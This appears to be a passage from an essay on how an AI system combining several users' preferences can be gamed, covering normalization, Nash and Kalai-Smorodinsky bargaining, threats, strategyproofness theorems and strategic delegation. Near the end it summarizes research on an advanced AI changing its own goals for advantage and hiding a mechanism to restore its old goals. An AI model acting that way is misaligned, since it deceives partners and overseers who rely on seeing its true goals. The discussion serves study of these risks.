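Matching the weights to a forecast has another drawback. The largest gap a person can report between options i and j is the square root of 1/qᵢ + 1/qⱼ. If C has a weight of 1 percent and A and B share the rest equally, the largest gap is about 2 between A and B but about 10 between A and C. Anyone who believes the forecast is wrong about C can exaggerate their view of C while giving up little elsewhere on their scale.

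Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want the weights to stay fixed, because weights that changed with new information would keep altering how the theories compare. They propose a fundamental prior, the probabilities that a decision-maker would assign before seeing any evidence. This suits their aim of treating the parties equally. But honest reporting requires weights that follow the current contest, and a fundamental prior leaves out evidence about that contest. A designer therefore has to decide whether the weights should serve fairness or honesty, since one set would serve both only by coincidence.

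The three philosophers also recommend normalizing across all the decisions that might come up, not separately within each one. A group of ten people can illustrate their argument. Four rank the options C, B, A from best to worst, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. When only two options are available, each person's scale has the same gap between them, so the highest total goes to whichever option more people prefer. B then beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4, so the group's preferences form a cycle. A scale that covers all decisions together avoids this and lets a person care more about one decision than another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it is much harder to apply. For an office assistant, somebody would have to list every decision it might face and estimate how likely each one is, and those estimates would affect how much influence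 everyone has.

Another difficulty is that when people disagree about which options are close, no single set of weights can match all their beliefs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining preferences already requires a common set of probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. That is a fair answer about how the group should decide, but individuals can still act on their own beliefs when they report their preferences.

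Demski leaves open whether some variant of the method could allow for differing beliefs. One variant, suggested by the derivation, is to ask each person for their pivot probabilities and scale the report so that Σ pᵢⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)² equals 1. By the same inequality, anyone who stated their beliefs truthfully would then do best by reporting their utilities honestly. But people could also lie about their beliefs. Ben would gain by claiming that A is unlikely to be in a close race, because this would let him put a larger gap between A and the policies he prefers.

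## Misreporting risk attitudes and fallback positions under Nash bargaining

Range and variance normalization both choose a unit for each person's utilities and then add them up. Nash bargaining, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains instead and needs no common unit. Each gain starts from the disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if the group reaches no agreement. If uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x and dᵢ is the same person's utility at the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes

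(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would.

Suppose the office gets no assistant unless all three people agree on a policy, and each considers having no assistant exactly as bad as their worst policy. Everyone's gains then equal their scores in the original 0-to-1 table. Policy A gives Ben no gain, and C gives none to Ada or Chloe, so both have a product of 0. Policy B wins with a product of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the office can also draw lots, a 74 percent chance of B and a 26 percent chance of A gives a slightly higher product of 0.23.

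To change the outcome, Ben has to lie about how he feels about risk, or about how well he would do without an agreement. Simply exaggerating his utilities doesn't work. If he multiplies them all by 10, every product becomes ten times as large and the winner stays the same. If he adds a constant to all of them, his fallback rises by the same amount and his gains don't change.

### Where the product comes from

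*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the formula for two people from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) presents these conditions as four axioms. Pareto optimality means that no other agreement would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Symmetry means that people in interchangeable positions get equal gains. Scale invariance means that the agreement doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of anyone's utilities. Contraction independence means that the group keeps its chosen agreement if other options are removed.

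The proof rescales utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the available point with the highest product of utilities is (1, 1). If an available point had utilities summing to more than 2, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). The available points therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set whose upper edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) in the larger set, and by contraction independence it is also the solution in the original set.

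Range and variance normalization both violate contraction independence, so under those rules, adding an option that nobody wants can change the winner. Adding such an option has no effect on a Nash bargain with a fixed disagreement point.

Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. His bargainers therefore have no opportunity to lie about their tastes or make threats, but the users of an AI system may be able to do both.

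### Pretending not to mind risk

Ada and Ben have to divide 30 hours a week of the assistant's time, and if they can't agree, neither gets any. Let x be Ada's share, and let her utility be xᵃ and Ben's (1 − x)ᵇ. Someone with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral and values an even chance of all the hours or none as highly as half of the hours. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 is risk-averse and would give up that gamble for anything more than a quarter of the hours. The product xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ is highest where a/x = b/(1 − x), which gives Ada a share of

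x = a / (a + b).

If Ada's true exponent is 0.5 and Ben's is 1, she gets a third of the time, or 10 hours, when both report honestly. If she claims to be risk-neutral, she gets 15 hours.

Ada loses 5 hours by reporting honestly because the product rule gives more hours to whoever would take the bigger risk of a breakdown to get more. At an equal split, Ben would accept a 2 percent risk of losing everything to gain another 1 percent of the total hours, while Ada would accept only a 1 percent risk. The two risks become equal when she has a third of the hours and he has two thirds.

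Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981: a bargainer does better when a more risk-averse opponent with the same ranking of outcomes replaces the current one. Kıbrıs illustrates the resulting temptation with a negotiation over tariffs between the European Union and a country that wants to join. With Ada and Ben in their place, Ada's weekly hours depend on the two reports as follows:

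| | Ben reports risk neutrality | Ben reports risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ada reports risk neutrality | 15 | 20 |
| Ada reports risk aversion | 10 | 15 |

Ada does better in the top row and Ben does better in the left column, whatever the other reports. Such a report is called a dominant strategy. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two people divide a single good, the dominant strategy for each is to report a linear utility function, which means claiming to be risk neutral. If both do this, they get half each.

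A designer who expects this could divide the hours equally without asking either person anything. But equal division favors Ada. It gives her 5 hours more than honest bargaining would, because she could pretend to be less risk-averse than she was, while Ben was already risk-neutral.

The result also depends on Crawford and Varian's restriction that bargainers may not claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes this restriction and adds a coin toss that gives everything to one person if the reports leave no room for an ordinary compromise. The Nash solution always gives each person at least half of the utility they say they would get from the whole good. If Ben commits to his report first, he can exploit this by claiming that he needs three quarters of the hours to get half the utility he would get from all of them. Ada must then accept a quarter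 or go to the coin toss, which she values exactly as much as a quarter of the hours. If she commits first, she can get half.

Any division in which Ada gets between a quarter and a half is an equilibrium of this game, so the result depends on who commits first and who is willing to hold out. Gómez considers the restriction to risk-averse reports reasonable when an arbitrator runs the process. An AI system can act as the arbitrator and accept only risk-averse reports, which makes the misreporting predictable but doesn't prevent it.

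Most disagreements about an AI system involve more than one good, and people rank the outcomes differently. According to Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, nobody has a dominant strategy when those rankings are private too. However, Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found equilibria that match a market where everyone has the same income. The advice to claim risk neutrality therefore applies mainly to dividing something that everybody wants more of, such as computing time or a budget.

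### Which risks matter

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that Ada's deal under the product rule depends on her attitude to bad outcomes, above all to a breakdown in bargaining. She therefore doesn't have to pretend to be bold about everything. For any minimum share, however small, they can construct a bargainer who is more cautious than another about every gamble above that minimum but still gets a better deal against every opponent.

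For example, Ada could report that her utility rises in a straight line up to 15 hours and that she has no use for more. She would still get 15 hours. A system that estimated her risk attitude from ordinary choices, such as whether she buys refundable tickets, could predict those choices correctly and still miss the lie that affects her allocation.

In some negotiations, a bargainer can gain by claiming to be more cautious than she is. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement is itself a gamble that may turn out worse than no agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben can start a project with an even chance of earning $10,000. If it fails, each loses $1,000. If both are risk-neutral, they agree to split the earnings equally. If Ada says that losing a dollar hurts her three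 times as much as gaining one pleases her, her reported gain from the project shrinks, and the product rule gives her a larger share to make up for it. She gets $6,000 if the project succeeds, and Ben gets $4,000.

The economist Martin Osborne similarly found, in a model where bargainers are uncertain about each other, that a person may want to act in a way that makes them look more risk-averse than they are. So designers need to know whether an agreement removes risk or creates it before they can predict how people will lie about risk.

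### Kalai-Smorodinsky and the best possible gain

The main alternative to the product rule is Kalai and Smorodinsky's, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). A person's best gain is the most they could gain from any agreement that leaves the others no worse off than disagreement. Their rule gives everyone the same fraction of their best gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. This amounts to range normalization with the disagreement point at 0 and the best acceptable outcome at 1, except that the rule equalizes the scores instead of adding them. Multiplying one's utilities by a constant again has no effect, because the actual gain and the best gain change by the same factor.

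Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence and replaced it with individual monotonicity, under which a person shouldn't lose when the group's options expand without raising anyone else's best gain. The product rule can violate this. Suppose two people can each get a utility of 0.75 from a compromise, or either can get 1 while the other gets 0. Then a new option becomes available that gives the first person 1 and the second 0.7. The product rule switches to it, and the second person loses 0.05, so that person would have done better not to mention the new option. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution draws lots between the new option and the second person's favorite, which gives each of them an expected utility of about 0.77.

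Pretending not to mind risk still works under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Ada has an exponent of 0.5 and Ben is risk-neutral, she gets 38 percent of the hours by reporting honestly and 50 percent by claiming to be risk-neutral. The solution also gives people a reason to lie about their best gain. Suppose Ada has no use for more than 15 hours a week, and each hour up to that limit is worth the same to her. If she is honest, the product rule gives her 15 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her and Ben each two thirds of their best gain, so she gets 10 hours and he gets 20. If she pretends that she could use all 30 hours, she gets the 15 she wants.

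Ada can also exaggerate too much. Suppose she and Ben bargain without Chloe over policies A, B and C, and get no assistant if they fail to agree. With honest reports, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives a 91 percent chance of B and a 9 percent chance of A, which is worth 0.64 to Ada. If she keeps B at 0.6 but reports that A is worth 1.5 to her instead of 1, B looks like a smaller share of her best gain, and the chance of A rises to 23 percent. If she reports 2.5, B looks worse than a lottery between A and C, so the rule picks A or C with equal probability, which is worth only 0.5 to her.

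The same effect lets whoever draws up the list influence the result. C had no chance of being chosen when Ada and Ben reported honestly, but it set Ben's best gain. If someone removes it, B becomes Ben's best option, and the chance of A rises from 9 to 29 percent. Under the product rule, Ada and Ben get B for certain whether or not C is on the list. A designer who worries about people hiding or inventing extreme options therefore has a reason to prefer the product rule.

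### Threats

The greatest weakness of both rules is the disagreement point. Suppose Ada and Ben are risk-neutral and disagree about who should get one unit of budget. Ben also has stored work worth 20 units, which Ada can delete without losing anything herself. If she threatens to delete it unless they agree, disagreement gives her 0 and him −20. If they agree that she gets a share x of the unit, she gains x relative to disagreement and he gains 21 − x, because agreement saves his work. Nash bargaining maximizes the product x(21 − x), which rises until x = 10.5. Since only one unit is available, she gets all of it.

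The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does little better here. Ada's best gain is 1 and Ben's is 21, so it sets x equal to (21 − x)/21 and gives her 21/22 of the unit. It does respond less to smaller threats:

| Damage Ada threatens | Her share under the product rule | Her share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 units | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 unit | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 20 units | 1.00 | 0.95 |

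If Ada threatens to destroy something of Ben's worth as much as the amount in dispute, the product rule gives her the whole amount. Both rules count what Ben already owned as part of his gain from the agreement. In an office, Ada might threaten to withhold data that Ben's projects depend on. A large customer could similarly threaten to leave a service that smaller customers can't afford to run alone.

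Nash's first bargaining model left out threats, and he extended the theory to include them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Threats can be wasteful even if nobody carries them out. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study parties who spend resources on "guns" to improve their threats, which leaves less to share. When the parties are in similar positions, everyone does best under the equal sacrifice solution, which gives threats the least influence. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, while other rules can support complete disarmament if the gains from trade are large.

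Equal sacrifice means that everyone gives up the same amount of utility compared with their own best outcome. In the dispute over one unit of budget, Ada and Ben would each give up half, however much of his work she threatened to delete. But this rule compares people's utilities directly, so exaggeration works again. If Ada doubled all her reported utilities, she would get two thirds of the unit. Designers who choose the rule to discourage threats would again need to find a common scale.

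### Choosing the disagreement point for an AI system

In a wage negotiation, both sides know roughly what happens if the talks fail. When an AI system combines thousands of people's preferences, there may be no talks, so its designers have to choose the fallback outcome. They could use the status quo, the outcome people would reach if they all acted separately, or a lottery among stakeholders.

The status quo is the simplest choice. For the office, it means having no assistant. The designers can observe that fact, but they still have to ask people how much they would mind. Ben can improve the result by claiming that he would be fairly happy without an assistant. If Ada and Chloe stay honest and the office can draw lots, the product rule responds like this:

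| Utility Ben claims for no assistant | Result | Ben's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 74% B, 26% A | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | B for certain | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 89% B, 11% C | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 22% B, 78% C | 0.93 |

If Ada also claims 0.9, no policy or lottery appears good enough for both of them. The office then goes without an assistant, which is as bad for each of them as their worst policy. Ben's bluff is therefore risky against someone who might also bluff.

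In a large group, one person's bluff can sway the outcome in a way that no single false report could under a rule that adds utilities. The product rule requires everyone to gain from the agreement, so everyone has a veto. In the company of 300, one person from Ben's group could claim that the fallback is worth 0.9 to them while everyone else reports honestly. This person would then accept only lotteries that give C a chance of more than two thirds, although 200 people think C is the worst policy. A designer could reduce this problem by having a few representatives bargain for large groups, or by estimating the fallback's value from the same evidence for everyone instead of accepting individual claims.

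People can also change the status quo before the bargaining starts, by taking a larger share of a common resource or making others depend on them. The designers can prevent this by using records from before they announced the system. A past date also makes new threats useless, because Ada's disagreement point doesn't include anything she might do later. But it protects any advantages people had on that date, even those they gained unfairly.

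The designers could instead set the fallback by predicting the Nash equilibrium that people would reach without bargaining. This excludes threats that nobody would have a reason to carry out. If deleting Ben's work would take Ada even a little effort, she wouldn't do it without something to gain, so the designers would predict that she leaves his work alone. But the prediction relies on her reported preferences. If she says that deleting the files would save her a small storage fee, the designers will predict that she deletes them. The product rule then gives her the whole disputed unit, as it did when she threatened him openly. A game can also have several equilibria, and each person will argue for the one that gives them the strongest position. And for a new system, the designers have to guess what people could do without it.

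Under random dictatorship, the designers draw one stakeholder at random and adopt that person's favorite outcome. Using this as the fallback gives everyone some bargaining power, regardless of who could harm whom. In the office example, the fallback is a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C. When gains are measured from this fallback, honest reports under the product rule lead to a 56 percent chance of B and a 44 percent chance of A, which is worth 0.39 to Ben.

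If the office decided by the draw alone, Ben could do no better than name his true favorite. When the draw is only a fallback, his other scores matter too, and he can gain by understating his score for the compromise, B. If he reports 0.55 instead of 0.7, he seems to need a higher chance of B to be better off than under the draw. The chance of B rises to 63 percent, and his true expected utility rises to 0.44. If he reports less than 0.5, no agreement appears to improve on the draw for all three people, so the office holds the draw and his expected utility falls to 0.33.

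Random dictatorship doesn't remove threats either if the winner of the draw can choose any outcome. In the dispute over the budget, Ada could claim that her favorite outcome is to take the unit and delete Ben's work. An even chance of that outcome would make the draw so bad for Ben that the product rule would again give her everything. The designers could restrict the draw to a list of acceptable outcomes, but they would have to control who can add to the list. They would also have to verify people's identities, since anyone who registered twice would have twice the normal chance of winning.

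## Why no choice of scale removes every incentive to lie

Under every scale and bargaining rule described so far, somebody can gain from a false report. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s leaves little hope that a cleverer scale would fix this. Normalization is one step inside an aggregation rule, and the theorem applies to the whole rule, so it covers every possible scale.

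### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose an aggregation rule always selects a single outcome without using chance, at least three outcomes can each win under some set of reports, and stakeholders may have any preferences over the outcomes. If the rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial, which means that one particular stakeholder always gets their favorite among the possible outcomes, whatever the others report. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states equivalently that, when preferences are unrestricted, any rule that doesn't use chance is open to manipulation, has a dictator, or can produce no more than two outcomes.

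Most statements of the theorem are about rankings, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it also holds when people report utilities. Suppose Ada ranks the policies A, B, C, and her colleagues' reports stay fixed. Suppose also that the rule picks A when she scores B at 0.6, and picks B when she scores it at 0.9. If her true score is 0.9, she can get A, which she prefers, by reporting 0.6. To prevent this, the rule must pick the same policy for both reports. By the same reasoning, a strategyproof rule that never uses chance must ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another, which is what the 0-to-1 and equal-variance scales were meant to measure.

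### How one person ends up in charge

This proof for two people and three policies is based on an outline in lecture slides by Shah. Ada and Ben each rank policies A, B and C without ties. We assume that the rule is strategyproof and that each policy wins under some pair of rankings.

Such a rule must be monotonic, meaning that a winning policy still wins if people change their rankings without moving it below any policy they had ranked it above. Suppose the rule isn't monotonic, so that A wins at first but B wins after Ada changes her ranking in this way. If her old ranking put B above A, she could have gained by reporting the new one. If it put A above B, the new one does too, so anyone who truly holds the new ranking gains by reporting the old one. Either way, someone can gain by lying, which a strategyproof rule doesn't allow. If Ben then changes his ranking too, the same argument applies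 to him.

It follows that a policy wins if both people rank it first, because it wins under some pair of rankings and moving it to the top can't make it lose. This also means C can't win if both people prefer B to C. If C did win, they could both move B to the top without putting C below anything new, so C would still win. But B has to win, because both people now rank it first.

Now let Ada report A, B, C and Ben report B, A, C, from best to worst. C can't win, because both prefer A to it. Suppose A wins, and Ben then changes his report to B, C, A. C still can't win, because both prefer B to it. B can't win either, or Ben could have gotten it in the first case by lying. So A wins even though Ben ranks it last. He can't move it any lower, so by monotonicity A wins whenever Ada ranks it first.

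If B had won at the start instead, the same steps would have shown that Ben gets B whenever he ranks it first. The same argument shows that, for any two policies X and Y, either Ada gets X whenever she ranks it first or Ben gets Y whenever he ranks it first. Ada has this power over A, so Ben can't have it over B or C, because she might rank A first when he ranks one of them first. Setting X to B and Y to C therefore shows that Ada has the power over B, and swapping the two shows that she also has it over C, which makes her a dictator.

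With more people, the proof starts with everyone ranking A first and B last, then moves B to the top of one person's ranking after another. The winner is A at the beginning and B at the end, so some pivotal person's change must switch the result. A longer version of the argument above shows that this person is a dictator. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) uses a single proof of this type for both theorems. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) derives one theorem from the other in a computer-checked proof.

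### Adding lotteries and strength of preference

More strategyproof rules are possible when chance is allowed. Gibbard (1977) calls a scheme unilateral if only one person's report affects the result, and duple if only two outcomes are possible. He proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into lotteries is equivalent to a lottery over unilateral and duple schemes.

Random dictatorship is a lottery over unilateral schemes. To build a rule from duple schemes, the office could draw two policies at random and hold a majority vote between them. With the office's preferences, A beats both others and B beats C, so A has a two-thirds chance of winning and B has one third. Nobody can gain by voting for the policy they like less. But even if all three people liked A best, the draw would leave it out a third of the time.

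Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to any procedure that gives each person a finite number of possible reports, not counting reports that are best only in knife-edge cases. A form with whole-number scores from 0 to 10 is one such procedure. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies this theorem to an AI system that learns what several people want by watching each of them perform a task.

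An exact utility can take infinitely many values, so the 1978 theorem does not cover rules that ask for one. The economist Aanund Hylland dealt with these in 1980, in a paper he never published. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, state a version of his theorem with these conditions:

- There are at least three outcomes, and people judge lotteries by expected utility.
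- Each person has a single favorite outcome, but their utilities may otherwise take any values, including ties below the top.
- The rule is unanimous, meaning that an outcome wins for certain if it is everyone's favorite.

Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Some people may have a higher chance of being drawn than others, but these chances can't depend on the reports.

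The proof in that paper has a gap. In a correction, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) acknowledge that one step swaps two limits without justification and that they can repair it only with extra assumptions. The theorem doesn't depend on their proof, because Hylland had his own and *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (Nandeibam, 2013) gives another. Hylland and Nandeibam also let people have several favorites. This gives a weak random dictatorship, in which the person drawn always gets one of their favorites but other people's reports may affect which one. Not every weak random dictatorship is strategyproof. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that once ties are possible, no version of the equal-chance draw is both strategyproof and efficient.

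Range and variance normalization both select an outcome that is everyone's favorite, and so do the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions if everyone prefers that outcome to disagreement. None of these methods is a random dictatorship, so each must let someone gain by lying in some situation, even if it can choose outcomes by lottery.

Random dictatorship has a serious weakness, because it ignores compromises. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people, each with a different favorite but all with the same second choice, which has no chance of winning. The office's draw between A and C has a similar flaw, since all three people would prefer the mix of A and B that they could reach by bargaining. Gibbard proves that a strategyproof rule based on rankings can't always avoid this kind of waste unless it has an ordinary dictator.

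If a designer gives up unanimity, strength of preference can affect the result without rewarding lies. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use a rule of this type by the computer scientists Feige and Tennenholtz. The system draws one person and looks at the score s, between 0 and 1, that this person gave to their middle option out of three. Their favorite wins with probability (4 − s²)/6, the middle option with probability (1 + 2s)/6, and their least favorite with probability (1 − s)²/6. If the middle option's true utility is u, the person's expected utility is

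(4 − s² + u + 2us)/6,

which is highest when s = u. Honesty is therefore best, but even a unanimous favorite never has more than a two-thirds chance of winning.

Van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà, in *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, describe a large class of strategyproof rules for people who judge lotteries by expected utility. According to Dutta and colleagues, they also show that any sufficiently smooth rule of this kind must be unilateral. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a full description of all such rules remains a long-standing open problem, but they give an exact but indirect test. A rule is strategyproof if and only if each person's menu of possible results depends only on other people's reports, and an honest report always gets that person their favorite item on the menu. The 0-to-1 scale fails this test. When Ada and Chloe report honestly,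 Ben's menu contains A and B, and he prefers B, but an honest report gets him A.

### Ways around the theorems

Each assumption behind these results suggests a type of defence:

| Assumption | How to relax it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At least three outcomes can win | Offer only two | Whoever picks the two gains power |
| People may have any preferences | Use a rule suited to preferences of a known shape | Real preferences may not fit |
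| Nobody pays for influence | Charge money or points | Budgets affect the result |
| Honesty must be best in every case | Accept honesty on average, or plan for the lies people will tell | The result depends on people's beliefs |
| A false report costs nothing | Learn from choices that affect the person directly | Few decisions supply such evidence |

A majority vote between two outcomes is strategyproof, but splitting a larger decision into a series of two-way votes doesn't preserve this. Suppose three people rank the policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the winner of a vote between A and B then faces C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the first round and C wins the second. If the first person votes for B in the first round instead, B wins both rounds and that person avoids C, their worst outcome. The theorem applies to the series because any of the three policies could win it.

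Restricting preferences can help a lot. In the office, everyone's utility falls steadily as the assistant's independence moves away from their favorite level, so the group can adopt the median favorite without giving anyone a reason to lie. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers an odd number of people whose preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, in which case choosing that winner is strategyproof. But this result covers only lies that leave some Condorcet winner in place, and a real system also needs a rule for cases where none exists. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences about real-world tasks are simple enough for such restrictions to hold.

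Dutta and colleagues examine a different restriction, under which people never have very slight preferences. They construct a rule for two people and three outcomes that gives a compromise some chance of winning. Suppose any two outcomes that a person values differently are at least 0.1 apart in utility. If Ada and Ben decide without Chloe, the rule can give B a 9 percent chance, with A and C sharing the rest equally. If B's chance were any higher, someone who liked B best and A almost as much could gain by naming A as their favorite. The compromise's chance shrinks to zero as the smallest possible difference does. Limiting a form to eleven possible scores doesn't satisfy this condition, because the restriction is on people's actual preferences.

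Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the best-known payment scheme, each person pays for the loss that their report causes to others. Each person then does best by reporting honestly, and the outcome with the highest total value wins. The mechanism assumes that people value outcomes in money, so it uses money as a common unit and counts a dollar the same for everybody. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) instead gives each person a budget of tokens. Honest reporting is then approximately optimal, provided that participants' repeated spending decisions settle into nearly optimal ones.

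Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging lies by making them harm the person who lies. In their example, three people vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random. If the other two votes go to different options and a voter's favorite is the third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie. The voter does better by switching to their second choice whenever they value it more than the average of the three, which is true of a third of possible utility functions. If each person also gets the option they vote for, and cares about that as much as about the group's result, the share falls to a ninth. Similarly, a worker who demonstrates a task while doing their actual job can't give a misleading demonstration without doing the job badly.

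Designers can also allow for false reports and plan for an equilibrium in which people misreport. This helps only if people's best reports depend on what others do. If everyone had a report that was best whatever others did, the system could ask for true preferences and compute that report for them. The combined procedure would be strategyproof, and the theorems would apply to it.

### Why the equal-variance result is consistent with the theorem

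The argument for honesty under variance normalization applies only to a person who has little influence and whose beliefs match the weights. This argument doesn't contradict the theorem, because a strategyproof rule must make honesty the best strategy whatever that person believes about the others' reports.

Ben's most extreme lie under that scale is to report scores of 0, 1 and 0.5 for A, B and C. If he is sure that only A and B can tie, this lie gives him 47 percent more expected benefit than an honest report, but if he thinks all three ties are equally likely, it gives him 32 percent less. Different weights would change which beliefs make honesty best, but no weights would make honesty best for every belief.

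### Whether manipulability matters in practice

The theorems establish only that some situation rewards a lie, not how common such situations are, whether anyone would recognize them or how much damage the lie would do. In the office, Ben's lie on the 0-to-1 scale replaces a policy with a total of 2.0 by one with a total of 1.8. Random dictatorship would prevent the lie, but its expected total is only 1.67, which is lower than the total with the lie. A vote between two policies drawn at random would raise the expected total to 1.93, but it would give up unanimity. In training on feedback from k labelers, a strategyproof method may in the worst case achieve only about 1/k of the best possible welfare.

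Fickinger and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding a profitable lie offers little protection in a common type of learning system, which averages the features of everyone's demonstrations and imitates the result. Someone who knows the other demonstrations can work out how far to exaggerate to pull the average toward their own ideal. The researchers' algorithm computes the best false demonstration in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the task, and it ran very quickly in a small simulated world. People with such software would gain at the expense of those who answered honestly.

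The harm can also be much greater than in the office case. Under variance normalization, strategic reports elected an option that nearly everyone considered the worst. The 0-to-1 scale avoided that result. Neither rule is strategyproof, so a designer choosing between them has to compare how much damage misreporting is likely to do under each.

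## Changing preferences instead of lying about them

If a system could read people's true preferences, nobody could gain by lying to it. But people could still gain influence by reshaping, which means changing their actual preferences or sending a delegate who has different ones. A lie works because the system acts on the false preferences someone reports, and it would act the same way if that person really came to hold them.

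### Ben's change of heart

Suppose the office assistant reads everyone's preferences perfectly, puts them on the 0-to-1 scale and adds them up. Ben values policies A, B and C at 0, 0.7 and 1, and the assistant chooses A. He then spends a month reading about the merits of assistants that ask before they spend money, and comes to value the policies at 0, 1 and 0.5. B wins, as it did when he falsely reported these numbers, and by his old values he gains the same 0.7. B is now his favorite policy, and someone who could examine his mind would find that he really holds these preferences.

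The same holds for any rule f. Let u be a person's old utility function, v the new one, and r everyone else's reports. After the change, the person gets f(v, r), the same outcome as if they had kept u and falsely reported v. So with the other reports fixed, the change gives them a better outcome, judged by u, if and only if the lie would have. A rule therefore removes the incentives to lie and to change preferences if it is strategyproof, and removes neither if it isn't.

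Reshaping his values can leave Ben worse off than lying about them, because he has to live with the new ones. If he later chooses a policy for a project of his own, he will pick B instead of C. Each of these choices loses him 0.3 by his old values, so three of them would outweigh his gain of 0.7. A smaller change avoids these losses. If he comes to value B at 0.95 and still values C at 1, B wins the office and he goes on choosing C whenever he decides alone.

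Ada can restore A by actually lowering the value she places on B to 0, but then she no longer likes the compromise, which she could still have accepted when she was only pretending to dislike B.

### What reshaping requires

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give three conditions that would usually hold when an advanced AI system wants to change its own goals. The system expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. They also explain why the system can't always get the same benefit by keeping its old goals and copying the behavior that the new ones would produce. Others may respond to the goals themselves, as the office assistant does when it reads Ben's mind.

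The change also has to last, because a colleague bargaining with Ben would have little reason to give way to his new preferences if he could drop them at will. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI system could hide a mechanism that restores its old goals later, so its partners would look for evidence that is hard to fake. The system might show them its code, or submit the code to a program that reveals only the system's goals.

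People can't adopt a preference just by deciding to, but they can choose company, news sources and public commitments that gradually make a position part of their identity. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be a real-life counterpart of reshaping preferences under the 0-to-1 scale, which rewards extreme scores. This is a conjecture, and people have many other reasons to be outraged.

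Organizations can do this more easily by appointing a representative who already has useful preferences. AI agents make it easier still, since their owners can rewrite their instructions or retrain them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) treats a user's visible choice of AI as a commitment device. The AI that others observe is also the one that will act, so the user can't look committed while keeping the option of backing out.

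### Delegates who disagree with the people they represent

Economists have studied strategic delegation since the 1950s, when Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain from a representative who is less eager for a deal. In *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, Segendorff (1998) works out what happens when both sides try this. Two nations each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each citizen has a taste parameter, which is the share they would like to spend on the private good. In each nation, a principal with a taste of 0.2 appoints a delegate, and the two delegates reach the Nash bargaining solution.

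| Arrangement | Delegates' taste for the private good | Share each nation spends on emissions | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain themselves | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates bargain, principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates bargain and also decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Both principals would be best off bargaining in person, but each can gain by sending a delegate who cares less about emissions. If the delegates also decide what happens if talks fail, appointing an indifferent delegate becomes a kind of threat, because failure would then leave the other nation with more pollution. Both nations end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much authority to hand over, and in equilibrium they hand over all of it.

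These delegates have more sharply curved utility functions than their principals, which is normally a disadvantage under the product rule, but their weaker interest in the public good more than offsets it. So the advice to appear risk-neutral, which holds when two people divide a single good, doesn't apply to delegates whose tastes also determine the disagreement point.

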